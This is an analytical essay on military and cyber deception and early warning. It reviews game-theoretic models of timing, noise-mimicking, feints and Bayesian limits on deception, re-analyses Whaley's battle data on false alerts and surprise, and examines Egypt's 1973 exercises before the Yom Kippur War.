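Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers. They describe such a resource by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker holds it back. Let w be the discount factor for future gains, T the stakes threshold and G(T) the average gain when the stakes s reach T. The resource is then worth

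V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

and the attacker picks the T that makes V largest. Suppose the stakes are again the throw of a die, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. If the resource has only a 10% chance of lasting another period unused, the attacker should use it at once, however low the stakes. If it is certain to last, the attacker should save it for a 4 or more. Higher stealth works the other way: when use doesn't endanger the resource at all, there is no reason to wait.

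A nuclear first strike is an extreme case, with practically zero stealth because nobody can surprise the same defender with it twice. Its persistence may be close to 1 if it exploits a habit the defender doesn't know it has. With S = 0, P = 1 and the same discount factor, the attacker should hold out for a 5. If the stakes double with each face of the die, from 1 up to 32, it should hold out for the highest face. Axelrod and Iliev think stakes in international affairs are skewed roughly this way, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones.

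Waiting is not always best, even for a patient owner. If the owner risks losing the resource at a constant rate per year, waiting for the next important event is riskier in peacetime, when such events are rare. Axelrod, who credits William Harris with the point, concluded that the owner may therefore prefer to use the resource in peacetime to influence the other side's defence investments and force posture. An opponent planning no attack might likewise stage alerts so that the defender buys the wrong radars or keeps its crews at the wrong readiness.

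### What a quiet record shows

An attacker who is waiting for high stakes leaves the same record in low-stakes periods as no attacker at all. If the attacker might act in any year, 50 years without an attack rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about 6% a year. But if only two of those years brought a crisis serious enough for the attacker to act, the other 48 contain no information about this attacker, and the defender can rule out only a rate above 78% per crisis at the same confidence. The defender can't easily correct for this, because it doesn't know the attacker's threshold and so doesn't know which years to count.

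Axelrod and Iliev warn computer defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had earlier suspected that leaders are overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. A long run of correct predictions in unimportant years could cause that overconfidence.

How much patience to expect from an attacker depends on how "stakes" are defined, and Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, find the concept too poorly defined to be useful. They point out that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political environment. They also object that stakes overlap with gains, and that the model ignores the losses an attacker suffers when the victim discovers an operation. Finally, they reject the assumption that each period's stakes are independent of the previous period's.

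The last objection matters most for warning, because crises build up over days. Axelrod and Iliev accepted that, over very short intervals, stakes may depend on earlier stakes. They also meant G(T) to include losses, though their formula doesn't show them separately. The vagueness is harder to answer, because a defender who wants to know which years to count needs some way to recognise when the stakes are high for the opponent, and neither paper gives one.

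Paulson and Griffin replace stakes with a gain and a loss to the attacker for each date. If both are constant or shrink steadily, the best time to attack is immediately or never. A quiet record would then be much better evidence of safety, because an attacker who was ever going to act would already have done so. Axelrod and Iliev agree that constant stakes favour immediate use, and give the example of criminals who steal credit card details. The dispute is therefore about how much the opponent's incentives vary, and between nuclear states they probably vary a great deal.

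When Paulson and Griffin let the gain drift up and down at random, the best date varied widely. Larger swings favoured early use with one set of parameters and later use with another. They also picked the best date in each simulated run with hindsight, which no attacker has, so the simulations are a poor guide to when an attacker would act.

The evidence that real attackers wait is thin. Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to four cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and found that most fit. But they judged the stakes and stealth after the event. The model also allows for early use when stakes are high, stealth is high or persistence is low, so it would be hard to find an early attack that didn't fit.

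Axelrod and Iliev's most informative case is China's halt of rare-earth exports in September 2010, which doesn't fit their theory. China stopped the exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, and Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not make the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the threat for something more important. If governments are often this impatient, a quiet record is somewhat more reassuring than the theory implies, though one case of economic pressure can't show that they are.

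### Hiding in natural noise

In these timing models the defender does nothing. Noor and Payró's working paper *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (2026) adds a defender who listens and draws conclusions. The defender is a prey animal in a forest that is either safe or dangerous. In a safe forest, natural noise occurs in each period with a fixed probability, whatever happened before. A dangerous forest also contains a predator, whose steps towards the prey each sound exactly like natural noise. For a warning system, natural noise would be routine exercises, test launches and technical faults, and the predator's steps would be preparations for an attack.

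Each period has the same order:

1. The prey chooses whether to be vigilant or relaxed, and the predator chooses whether to attack. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. If there is no attack, nature makes a noise or stays silent.
3. The predator, which can tell what nature did, decides whether to take a step.
4. The prey hears either noise or silence and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

A vigilant prey can't be caught and gets a payoff of k, between 0 and 1. A relaxed prey gets 1 if it survives and 0 if caught. An attack on a relaxed prey is more likely to succeed the more steps the predator has taken. The predator cares only about catching the prey and is willing to wait indefinitely.

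The prey does best to relax if its belief in danger is at most 1 − k, even if a predator would be certain to attack and succeed. With k = 0.7, that limit is 30%. The predator always steps when nature makes a noise, because the noise hides the step completely and stepping adds no risk of detection. It only has to decide whether to step when nature is silent. A step then turns a silence into a noise, which Noor and Payró call manipulation.

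Suppose the prey initially believes there is a 20% chance that the forest is dangerous. If the predator steps only when natural noise covers the sound, a dangerous forest sounds exactly like a safe one. The prey's belief stays at 20% and it never becomes vigilant, however close the predator gets. Noor and Payró call this a Moriarty strategy, after Sherlock Holmes's enemy. The prey is reasoning correctly, because its belief is accurate and vigilance isn't worthwhile at those odds.

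Now suppose the prey starts at 50%. Perfect mimicry would leave it at 50%, which is too high for it to relax completely. The predator needs to bring the belief down, and Noor and Payró's solution is for it to make more noise. If the prey expects a predator to be noisy, silence becomes evidence of safety. They look for the strategy that brings the belief down to the limit as quickly as possible with the least added noise. When the current belief in danger is μ, this strategy fills a natural silence with probability

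ρ = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − μ) / (kμ)

With k = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, ρ is 0.57. If nature makes a noise half the time, the chance of hearing one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 79%, in a dangerous forest and 50% in a safe one. The chance of silence is therefore 21% in the dangerous forest and 50% in the safe one, so one silence lowers the prey's belief that the forest is dangerous to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.50), or 30%. The prey can then relax, and after that the predator steps only when a natural noise covers the sound.

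If the prey hears a noise instead, its belief rises to 61%. Silence must now be even less likely in a dangerous forest to bring the belief down to 30%, so the predator raises ρ to 0.73. The table continues the calculation for as long as the prey keeps hearing noises.

| Noises so far | Belief in danger | Chance that the predator fills a natural silence | Chance of noise next, with a predator present |
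|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 79% |
| 1 | 61% | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 73% | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 91% | 96% |

The last column shows the trace this predator leaves. In a safe forest the chance of another noise is 50% after any run of noises, but here it rises with the length of the run. Noor and Payró compare this to the "hot hand" in sport, where a streak becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. They also show that a predator can't avoid the pattern by adding noise at a constant rate, because the only constant rate that works in the equilibria they study is zero. The predator either adds no noise, which mimics nature perfectly and leaves no trace, or adds noise that depends on what came before.

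A defender could look for this by checking whether another alert is more likely after three in a row than after one. In the example, three noises in a row have a 63% chance with a predator and a 12.5% chance without one, a likelihood ratio of 5. The test would be harder in practice because false alarms also come in streaks. A faulty component can set off several in a week, and armies hold exercises in particular seasons. The defender would need to know well how false alarms usually cluster before it could recognise a suspicious streak.

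The result for a suspicious prey also has a problem. By Noor and Payró's own formulas, the chance that a predator has produced nothing but noise levels off at 57% as the run gets longer, yet they write that a silence will almost surely come eventually. When no silence comes, the prey's belief rises towards certainty instead of falling to 30%. Their condition for this kind of equilibrium requires the belief to end at or below 30% with probability one when a predator is present, and the example doesn't meet it. A predator using this strategy would still produce the streaks, but there is less reason to expect a predator to use it.

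The same paper has a second family of equilibria, in which the prey relaxes until it has heard a certain number of noises and is vigilant part of the time after that. At that point the predator stops filling silences and attacks with some probability in each later period. These equilibria don't depend on lulling the prey, and they seem closer to how a warning centre would behave, since a centre can raise its readiness by degrees.

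For staged alerts, the model's biggest limitation is that every noise brings the predator closer, so adding noise helps the predator whatever the prey concludes. An opponent who sends bombers towards a border and turns them back may be no nearer to a successful attack, and gains only if the defender's response changes in a way that helps the opponent. The model also has no counterpart to warning fatigue, because a noise never lowers the prey's belief in danger and only silence can reassure it.

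The predator also can't make the forest quieter, whereas an attacking army can shut down its radios, for instance, and the lull is then a warning sign. Noor and Payró acknowledge that their results would change if a predator's presence frightened other animals into silence. The unlimited patience is also unrealistic, because the attack in the Moriarty equilibrium comes only after an infinite wait, while real governments lose power and weaknesses get repaired.

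### When a costly false move is worth making

Unlike a predator's step, a feint uses resources that the attacker would rather have elsewhere. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, model an attacker who divides a force between two places. In the simplest version, only one place matters, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender sees a signal that points to one of the places. The more force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there. The defender then divides a force the same size as the attacker's between the two places. The attacker's payoff is its force at the place that matters minus the defender's force there.

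Suppose moving another 1% of the attacker's force to the decoy raises the chance of a false signal by three percentage points, and the defender keeps 75% of its force wherever the signal points and 25% at the other place. A false signal then draws half of the defender's force away from the real target. On average, the move draws away 3% of one half, or 1.5% of a force, while the attacker gives up 1% of its own force at the real target, so the move is worthwhile. If the defender ignored signals, the move would draw nothing away and the attacker would not feint.

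The attacker's equilibrium strategy depends on how well the signal reveals its deployment. Hendricks and McAfee separate the cases using a signal whose chance of pointing to a place equals the share of the attacker's force there. The table shows this case and the two extremes, with payoffs as fractions of a whole force.

| Signal | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure noise | Sends nearly everything to the real target | Splits its force almost evenly | 1/2 |
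| Chance equal to share of force | Has many equally good divisions | Follows the signal closely enough to cancel any advantage | 0 |
| Almost perfect | Sends everything to the real target, or just under half | Sends 3/4 to the place indicated | 1/4 |

When the signal is noisy, the attacker always makes a small feint. When the signal is revealing, small feints don't work, and making a large feint every time would fail because the defender would infer the opposite of what the signal indicates. The attacker therefore feints only some of the time, and when it does, it uses more than half of its force as the decoy.

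A rational defender discounts a revealing signal but still follows it. If the defender's payoff is the logarithm of its own force at the real target, leaving either possible target empty would be disastrous. With an almost perfect signal, the attacker in equilibrium then feints a quarter of the time, so the signal is right 75% of the time and the defender sends 75% of its force to the place indicated. If the defender is instead risk-neutral, the attacker feints half the time, so the signal carries no information about the real target and the posterior stays at the prior of 50%. The defender must still favour the place indicated, because a defender known to ignore the signal would face an undisguised attack every time.

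Better surveillance can help the attacker. Once the signal is more revealing than the dividing line, further improvement lets the attacker send a false signal with a smaller decoy, one only slightly larger than the main force. Axelrod had suggested in 1979 that better observation might increase the potential for deception. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, this result depends on the signal showing only which place is getting the larger force. A defender who could measure both forces would also notice the smaller one.

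Their main historical example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies built a phantom army near Dover out of inflatable tanks, plywood aircraft and radio traffic, and 19 German divisions stayed near Calais after the landings. Hendricks and McAfee treat this as a noisy signal, to which a rational defender would respond by dividing its forces about equally and shifting them slightly. But the German high command concluded that Normandy was the diversion. One likely reason is that the Allies were also feeding false information to known German agents, whose reports were much less reliable than the Germans believed.

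The model fits troops better than missiles because the only mistake its defender can make is to put forces in the wrong place, whereas a nuclear defender misled by a feint may launch. The model also assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, which leaves out the possibility that both sides lose.

### How far an opponent can deceive a Bayesian

A general limit applies to all of these results. If a defender updates by Bayes' rule with the right model, its average posterior equals its prior. The probability of seeing a piece of evidence, multiplied by the probability of attack given that evidence, is the probability that the evidence and an attack occur together. Adding this up over everything the defender might see gives the overall probability of attack, which is the prior. In the forest example, the prey has a 64% chance of hearing a noise first and ending at 61%, and a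 36% chance of hearing silence and ending at 30%. Its average posterior is therefore 50%, the same as its prior.

A defender with the right model knows how often each kind of evidence appears with and without an attack, given what the opponent does to produce it. Against such a defender, an opponent can make some observations reassuring only by making others more alarming. If the opponent is hostile, its activity on average raises the defender's suspicion or leaves it unchanged. When a predator is present, the prey's belief that one is there averages 54% after the first period.

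The same reasoning limits how often a hostile opponent can reassure the defender. To lower the prey's belief that a predator is present from 50% to 30%, evidence must raise the odds against a predator from 1 to 7/3, so it must be at least 7/3 times as probable without a predator as with one. Since its probability without a predator can't exceed 1, its probability with one can't exceed 3/7, or about 43%. Noor and Payró's predator succeeds exactly that often, so no other strategy could do better. By the same calculation, a state preparing an attack can lower a defender's belief that it is doing so from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 at most about 10% of the time.

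An opponent can do better than this only if the defender has the wrong model, such as the careless rule that halves the prior after every false alarm. Halving would be correct only if that one alarm had accounted for about half of the total probability of attack. A machine-learning detector trained only on peaceful years would have a related fault, because it would have learned how innocent noise arises but not how an opponent adds to it.

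Wrong models matter even when messages don't directly affect payoffs. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, fully rational defenders ignore such messages. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, added players who reason less carefully. In many versions of his game, the rational players exploit the others without being fooled. An opponent who isn't sure which kind of defender it faces therefore has a reason to lie.

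Limited attention also weakens the protection, because the defender can apply Bayes' rule only to evidence they examine. If a crew no longer checks the third alarm of the night, it can't update its beliefs on what a check would have found.

Yet Hespanha argues in *Application and Value of Deception* that deception can arise even between strictly rational players. The limit fixes the average posterior but not how widely posteriors vary, so an opponent who imitates innocent noise can make every alarm less informative. The staged alerts that cut the posterior after the daily detector's alarm from 9% to 0.9% leave the average unchanged, because alarms also become more common. However, a defender who gets ready at 2%, as in the inspection game, would respond to an alarm at 9% but not at 0.9%.

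Staging alerts works only if the defender expects such alerts from peaceful states too. If only states planning an attack staged them, each extra alert would make the defender more suspicious. An opponent whose forces already exercise often and test missiles every month is therefore better placed to stage alerts than one whose forces are usually quiet.

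## Counts from 224 battles: false alerts and surprise

If false alerts make a defender less watchful, attackers should achieve surprise more often after them. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1980 study for the CIA's research office, tested this on 224 battles fought between 1914 and 1973. Attackers achieved surprise in 24 of the 26 battles that followed at least one false alert (92%), and in 132 of the 198 that did not (67%). If false alerts made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance only about once in 250 tries.

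Most of this gap is probably due to deception rather than the cry-wolf effect. In nearly all the battles that followed false alerts, the attacker had also used deception, and deception was associated with surprise whether or not there had been false alerts.

### Where the battles came from

The data came from Barton Whaley, an American historian of military deception. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) covered 168 battles from 16 wars. By 1979 he had enlarged the set to 232 battles from 20 wars, and the false-alert table includes 224 of them. He counted a battle as a surprise if the victim had not predicted the attack, and as a deception if the attacker tried to mislead the victim, whether or not it worked.

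For the original set, Whaley tried to find every strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, campaign or major battle, and found 68 cases. He then selected 47 examples of tactical surprise or deception, and 53 battles for which there was specific evidence of neither, because he wanted the sharpest possible contrast. The enlarged set kept these three groups, and Van Vleet (1985) still used them to list the battles when he re-analysed the set for US Army planners in *Tactical Military Deception*.

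The 67% therefore depends on how many battles without surprise Whaley decided to add, and is not the rate at which attackers achieve surprise in war. He also looked for battles that had neither deception nor surprise, which makes the two go together more closely in his data than they do in war generally. Anything that tends to accompany deception, as false alerts did, will then seem to accompany surprise as well. Whaley knew that his battles were not a statistical sample, avoided statistical tests and warned readers against applying his figures to other battles.

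Whaley also knew the outcomes of the battles when he coded them. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalled that about halfway through the research he adopted a rule of thumb to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He would therefore have missed more deceptions in battles where nobody reported surprise. He probably missed more false alerts in those battles too, because a historian explaining why an army was caught unprepared will look for earlier alarms, but has little reason to record them if the army was ready.

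Whaley also gave no definition of "false alert" comparable to his explicit criteria for surprise and deception. His examples include correct reports of a planned attack that the attacker then postponed. His table has no column for missing information, so he appears to have treated a battle with no recorded false alert as one that had none.

### Separating battles with and without deception

The 1980 study also gives the counts separately for battles in which the attacker did and did not use deception.

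| Battles with surprise | After false alerts | Without false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Attacker did not use deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
| All battles | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

False alerts make little difference within each of the first two rows. The gap in the bottom row is much wider because attackers used deception in 88% of the battles that followed false alerts, but in only 58% of the others. Since surprise was about three times as common with deception as without it, surprise would have been more common in the first column even if false alerts had no effect. This is called confounding, which happens when a third factor, here deception, is associated with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and makes them look more closely connected than they are.

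Applying the rates in the right-hand column to the 26 battles with false alerts shows how much of the gap deception explains. At those rates, the 23 battles with deception would have produced 21.2 surprises and the other three 0.9, a total of about 22, or 85%. The actual number was 24. About 18 of the original gap's 26 percentage points are therefore associated with deception, and the remaining 7 points amount to about two battles.

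Two battles could easily be due to chance. If 23 false alerts had fallen at random among the battles in the deception row and three among those in the other row, at least 24 of the 26 would have coincided with surprise about 22% of the time.

They could also result from how the battles were coded. In Whaley's original count of 163 battles, attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 that followed false alerts and in 85 of the other 143. That leaves three battles with false alerts but no surprise. The enlarged set has only two, so at least one must have been reclassified or dropped. If just one of the 23 surprises in the deception row had been coded as no surprise, the rates in that row would be 96% and 92%, leaving little difference to explain.

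Whaley saw a trend towards more surprise as false alerts accumulated, but it rests on a difference of one battle. Attackers achieved surprise in eight of ten battles after one false alert and in nine of ten after two or more. The same data show an equally strong pattern for Fridays, when 12 of 14 attacks achieved surprise (86%, compared with 85% after one or more false alerts). Whaley could not explain the Friday result, and with seven days to compare, one is likely to stand out by chance.

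These counts don't show that false alerts are harmless, because there are too few data to distinguish a strong effect from no effect. With deception, attackers already achieved surprise 92% of the time, so false alerts could have added at most 8 percentage points. Any larger effect would have to appear in battles without deception, and only three of those followed false alerts. Even if false alerts doubled the chance of surprise in such battles, from 31% to 62%, three battles would still produce one surprise or none about a third of the time.

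Comparing only battles with deception could hide part of the effect of staged alerts, because a staged alert is itself a deception and may be why the coders recorded deception in a battle. But the 1980 study found that attackers rarely planned the false alerts. Most of the recorded deception must therefore have been of other kinds, such as feints or false documents, so the comparison is fair for most of the cases.

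A separate collection of battles would be the best check. But in 2007 Whaley knew of only three substantial analyses of his work and no real attempt to replicate it. William Harris wrote a critique for RAND in 1973, and in 1982 Ronald Sherwin analysed 93 strategic deceptions from the enlarged set. The third was Van Vleet's thesis, which examined how warnings and postponed schedules affected the results of battles, but none of its 61 tables is about false alerts. Sherwin and Van Vleet both used Whaley's own data, so they could not independently confirm his results. Whaley wanted others to add the wars since 1973, including the Iran-Iraq War and the two wars against Iraq.

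### False alerts that nobody planned

Many false alerts began as accurate warnings. Whaley found that in at least five of his 17 surprises after false alerts, some of the earlier warnings had given the attacker's real date, but the attacker then postponed the operation. The five were the German attacks on Poland in 1939, on the Netherlands, Belgium and France in May 1940, and on the Soviet Union in 1941. The three attacks of May 1940 were launched on the same day under one plan, so the count treats a single series of postponements as three separate cases. Counting them once would reduce the 17 of 20 to 15 of 18. The chance calculations above treat every battle as independent, so this overlap makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

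Whaley found that attackers postponed 44% of the 162 operations with a planned date and brought forward 5%. Bad weather and poor administration were the main reasons for postponement. Attackers achieved surprise in 65% of the postponed operations and 58% of those he counted as on time. He attributed the difference to the cry-wolf effect, but it could also be chance. He also counted an operation as on time whenever he lacked information about its schedule.

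The postponements of 1939 to 1941 damaged the reputations of good informants. One was Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who passed the dates of the western offensive to the Dutch. Whaley writes that Oster and the Soviet sources Richard Sorge and Rudolf Rössler received undeserved black marks just before their final, correct warnings. The recipients of their reports had come to trust them less. Some loss of trust is reasonable after a false report, but it went too far if the recipients ignored the possibility that the attack had been postponed.

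Suppose a defender thinks an informant is equally likely to have access to the enemy's plans or to be inventing dates. If attackers postpone 44% of their operations, an informant with real access will often name a day when nothing happens, while an inventor will do so nearly every time. One date that passes without an attack should therefore lower the defender's confidence that the informant has access from 50% to about 31%. A defender who assumes that a genuine informant is never wrong will lower it to zero and ignore the next warning. An attacker can thus discredit a defender's best sources just by being indecisive, as Hitler was in the winter of 1939–40.

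The 1980 study cites the British raid on Peenemünde, the German rocket research station on the Baltic, as a case where desensitisation was a by-product. Before the raid in August 1943, British bombers on their way to other targets had repeatedly set off alarms there, and people at the station had become used to alarms without bombs. The British gained this advantage without extra effort, because they were making those flights anyway.

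Its planned case is the German breakout through the English Channel in February 1942. The warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* had to pass close to the British coast on their way from Brest to Germany. The Germans had gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar beforehand, so the operators became used to it. Heavy jamming on the day then seemed less unusual than if it had started suddenly.

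The Channel case is closer to missile warning than the others because the Germans influenced how operators interpreted their own sensors. But it doesn't show how much the gradual increase in jamming contributed, since strong jamming would have made the radar less useful even to an operator who recognised it immediately. It also differs from a series of staged alerts because the British operators' idea of a normal day changed a little at a time, without repeated false alarms. There may have been no single day on which the change was large enough to cause concern.

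Attackers seldom planned false alerts, and there are two possible explanations. They may have found the method too risky, because an alert can lead the defender to reinforce the place they intend to attack. Or they may not have needed it, because postponements and routine activity produced false alerts anyway. The records don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a run of false alerts before 1973 was weak evidence that the enemy was staging them. The best-known exception is Egypt's exercises before its attack in October 1973, at the very end of the period.

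### Alerts that no attack followed

Every battle in the data is an attack, so the counts can suggest how often surprise follows false alerts when an attack comes. They can't show how likely an alert is to be followed by an attack, which is what a defender who has just had a fifth false alert needs to know about the sixth. If two armies went through 100 border alerts and only the last led to an attack, the data would contain one battle, with surprise after false alerts. The data would omit a second pair of armies that had 100 alerts and never fought.

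The missing cases probably make false alerts look more useful to attackers than they are. If a staged alert leads the defender to reinforce the border and the opponent then calls off the attack, there is no battle and the failure isn't recorded. An opponent who can watch the defender will also tend to wait until its guard is down, as Axelrod's model of timing would suggest, since in that model the owner of a surprise saves it for a suitable occasion. Some of the 92% may therefore reflect the attackers' choice of moment rather than any effect of the alerts.

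Whaley also uses "surprise" in these counts to mean much more than failing to believe an alarm. He includes the Normandy landings because the Germans, although they expected an invasion, did not know its time, exact beaches or strength. A missile warning crew must first determine whether an attack is under way at all. By Whaley's standard, a crew that believed a genuine alarm but misjudged the target would count as surprised, even without warning fatigue.

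The armies in the data usually had days or weeks to weigh mixed reports, and Whaley found at least some warning in every case of strategic surprise. Their leaders had time to ask for more evidence and to explain away what they had. A missile crew has minutes and follows a procedure. In missile warning, strategic intelligence, which serves as the prior, is most like Whaley's cases because it also depends on reports of what an enemy is planning. A series of missed dates could lower the prior, just as it discredited Oster, but it would give no reason to distrust an infrared satellite, which does not depend on the enemy keeping to a schedule.

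## Conventional case histories: Egypt 1973, Ukraine 2022, Gaza 2023, Taiwan today

The attackers in Whaley's data seldom planned their false alerts, and Egypt is the exception usually cited. Its attack on Israel on 6 October 1973 is the best documented of the recent cases, with memoirs from both sides and many released files. Less documentation exists on Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine and Hamas's 2023 attack on Israel, and Taiwan has not been attacked.

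### Egypt: five years of exercises

Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Most of Israel's fighting strength was in its reserves, and its planners assumed they would have 24 to 48 hours' warning to call them up. Egypt therefore had much to gain from delaying the call-up by even a day.

Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War* describes a series of large exercises, code-named Tahrir ("Liberation"), that Egypt held in spring and autumn from 1968. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, each one made Israelis fear that Egypt was secretly planning something more. President Anwar Sadat also declared 1971 the year of decision in the conflict, but it passed without a war.

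Another scare came in December 1972, and again no attack followed. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records a discussion in which David Elazar, the chief of staff, raised the possibility of a combined Egyptian and Syrian attack but gave it a low probability. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, doubted the evaluations of both Elazar and Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence.

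In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack around the middle of May. Egypt was concentrating troops, artillery and bridging equipment near the canal. The Israeli army responded with an alert called Blue-White. It set up a new armoured division, began to mobilise reserves, moved emergency depots closer to the front and revised its plans for fighting Egypt and Syria at once. Zeira insisted that war was very unlikely. When no attack came, the army stood down, and Tovy reports that Zeira's standing rose.

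It was reasonable to trust Zeira somewhat more afterwards, but one quiet month is weak evidence about who judges better. Suppose, using invented figures, that Elazar had put the chance of war at 30% and Zeira at 2%. Peace then had a 70% chance if Elazar was right and a 98% chance if Zeira was, so the quiet month was only 1.4 times as probable on Zeira's estimate. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now have given Zeira a 58% chance of being the one who was right. If they had disagreed by the same amount in December, the two scares together would have justified 66%.

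The alert probably harmed Israel more by making later warnings less credible than through its expense. Some of the spending was still useful in October, because the new division and the forward depots remained. But anyone who wanted another mobilisation now had to argue against the man who had correctly judged in May that Egypt would not attack.

It is disputed whether the May 1973 alert was a false alarm. Most Israelis believe that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and that Israel's preparations deterred them. If so, the alert worked, but it looked like a false alarm because no attack came. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* uses the documents now available to argue against this account. It holds that Israel's measures concerned the medium and long term and could not have mattered within weeks, and that the army mobilised reserves for the Independence Day parade in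 Jerusalem. Tovy thinks it is unclear whether Egypt meant to fight in May.

### The exercise that became an attack

Egypt announced an exercise called Tahrir 41 for 1 to 7 October 1973. Israel knew in advance that the exercise scenario was to cross the canal and conquer the whole Sinai in seven days. Egypt's real plan was to cross and hold a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide.

Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September. On 4 October it released many of them and announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. The release barely weakened Egypt's front-line units, because they consisted of regular soldiers. Egypt had also been sending convoys of bridging equipment to the canal for several weeks. The crews hid part of their load before driving back west, so observers who watched them leave could easily have concluded that the equipment had left too.

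Other measures made the front look relaxed. Soldiers swam and fished in the canal until the morning of the attack. According to *The Yom Kippur War*, by Segal, Ahn and Jalota, Sadat had two small items printed in the newspaper *Al-Ahram* because Israel was known to read it closely. One invited officers to sign up for a pilgrimage to Mecca, and the other mentioned a ministerial meeting on 8 October. Most Egyptian officers also thought they were on an exercise. Division commanders learned the date of the war on 3 October, and brigade commanders on 5 October.

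American analysts drew the conclusion Egypt wanted. A preliminary assessment in Colby's *Post Mortem on Arab-Israeli Conflict* (1973), a CIA file compiled during the fighting, reports that they saw the activity of late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises and mobilisations. The assessment calls for the full inquiry to find out how this exercise had differed from the others and why analysts had discounted the differences. Segal and colleagues cite a CIA report of 5 October that noted one large difference: Egypt's exercise and alert activity was on a much larger scale than before.

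On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence was still explaining Egypt's preparations as part of the exercise, but Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) treats this as risk management, since Elazar acted against a danger that his intelligence chief called extremely unlikely. He was right not to let the estimate determine his response, but without the reserves his measures fell far short. Military intelligence changed its estimate early on 6 October, and Israel had about ten hours' warning before the attack began at about two in the afternoon.

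### Exercises or fixed ideas?

The best-known explanation of the surprise blames a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept" and puts little weight on the exercises. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Military intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the necessary aircraft or missiles before 1975. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed Zeira and his analysts for holding to this theory too rigidly. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) adds that Israelis thought of victory in purely military terms. Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still succeed if the war forced the superpowers to bring about negotiations. He had decided in October 1972 to fight a limited war.

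In terms of Bayes' rule, the Concept kept the prior low. The exercises lowered the likelihood ratio, because they gave Israel reason to expect troops and bridges near the canal in October whether or not Egypt meant to attack. Suppose that without the exercises, the preparations would have been ten times as probable before an attack as otherwise, that the exercises made them equally probable either way, and that Israel would have mobilised at a 15% posterior probability of attack.

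| Prior | Posterior with the exercise as cover | Posterior without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (someone who believes the Concept) | 1% | 9% |
| 20% (someone who doubts it) | 20% | 71% |

With these invented figures, the prior determines who mobilises, since the believer never does and the doubter always does, with or without the exercise. But if the uncovered preparations had been fifty times as probable before an attack as otherwise, the believer would have put the chance of attack at 34% without the exercise, and its cover would have determined whether the believer mobilised. The dispute is therefore partly about how alarming Egypt's preparations would have looked in a month with no exercise.

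The Syrian front offers a rough comparison, because Syria had no great exercise to explain its deployment. Colby's file describes the warning signs there as, at first glance, more numerous and less equivocal than on the Egyptian front. Israel put its forces on the Golan Heights on alert, laid new minefields and sent another armoured brigade, but still expected a raid or a battle lasting a day at most. Strong evidence with little cover did not make Israeli intelligence expect a full war, which suggests that the fixed idea mattered more than the cover. The comparison is imperfect because Israelis doubted that Syria would fight on the grounds that Egypt would not, so the Egyptian exercise may have made Syria's preparations seem less serious as well.

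The record of exercises was also too short to justify Zeira's confidence. If there was one exercise each spring and autumn from 1968, there were eleven before the last. Eleven exercises without an attack rule out, at 95% confidence, only attack rates above about 24% per exercise. From that record alone, an analyst could not have concluded that war was extremely unlikely. Most of his confidence must have come from elsewhere, and the Concept is the obvious source.

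The Concept also made the exercise more convincing. Tovy points out that the scenario, in which Egypt took the whole Sinai in a week, reassured Israelis that Tahrir 41 was only an exercise, because they thought Egypt plainly incapable of doing that. Someone who thought Egypt capable of a major offensive would have found the same scenario alarming.

The events of spring 1973 support the opposite conclusion. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* maintains that Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt that April, which met the Concept's condition for war, and that Israel therefore took the threat seriously. The aircraft made war no less possible in October, but by then Israel had regained its old confidence, most likely because May had passed quietly. If so, a false alarm that Egypt may never have planned did more to restore Israel's faith in the Concept than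 all the exercises did.

Other historians blame particular people and sources. Uri Bar-Joseph, whose argument The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises, points to the leaders' faith in a secret system known as the "special means of collection". In his account, Zeira left the system switched off while his superiors took its silence as a sign of peace. On 5 October, five of Zeira's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria disagreed with him and thought war certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the official estimate did not know this. These five had watched the same exercises as everyone else, so the repetition cannot have dulled their alertness very much.

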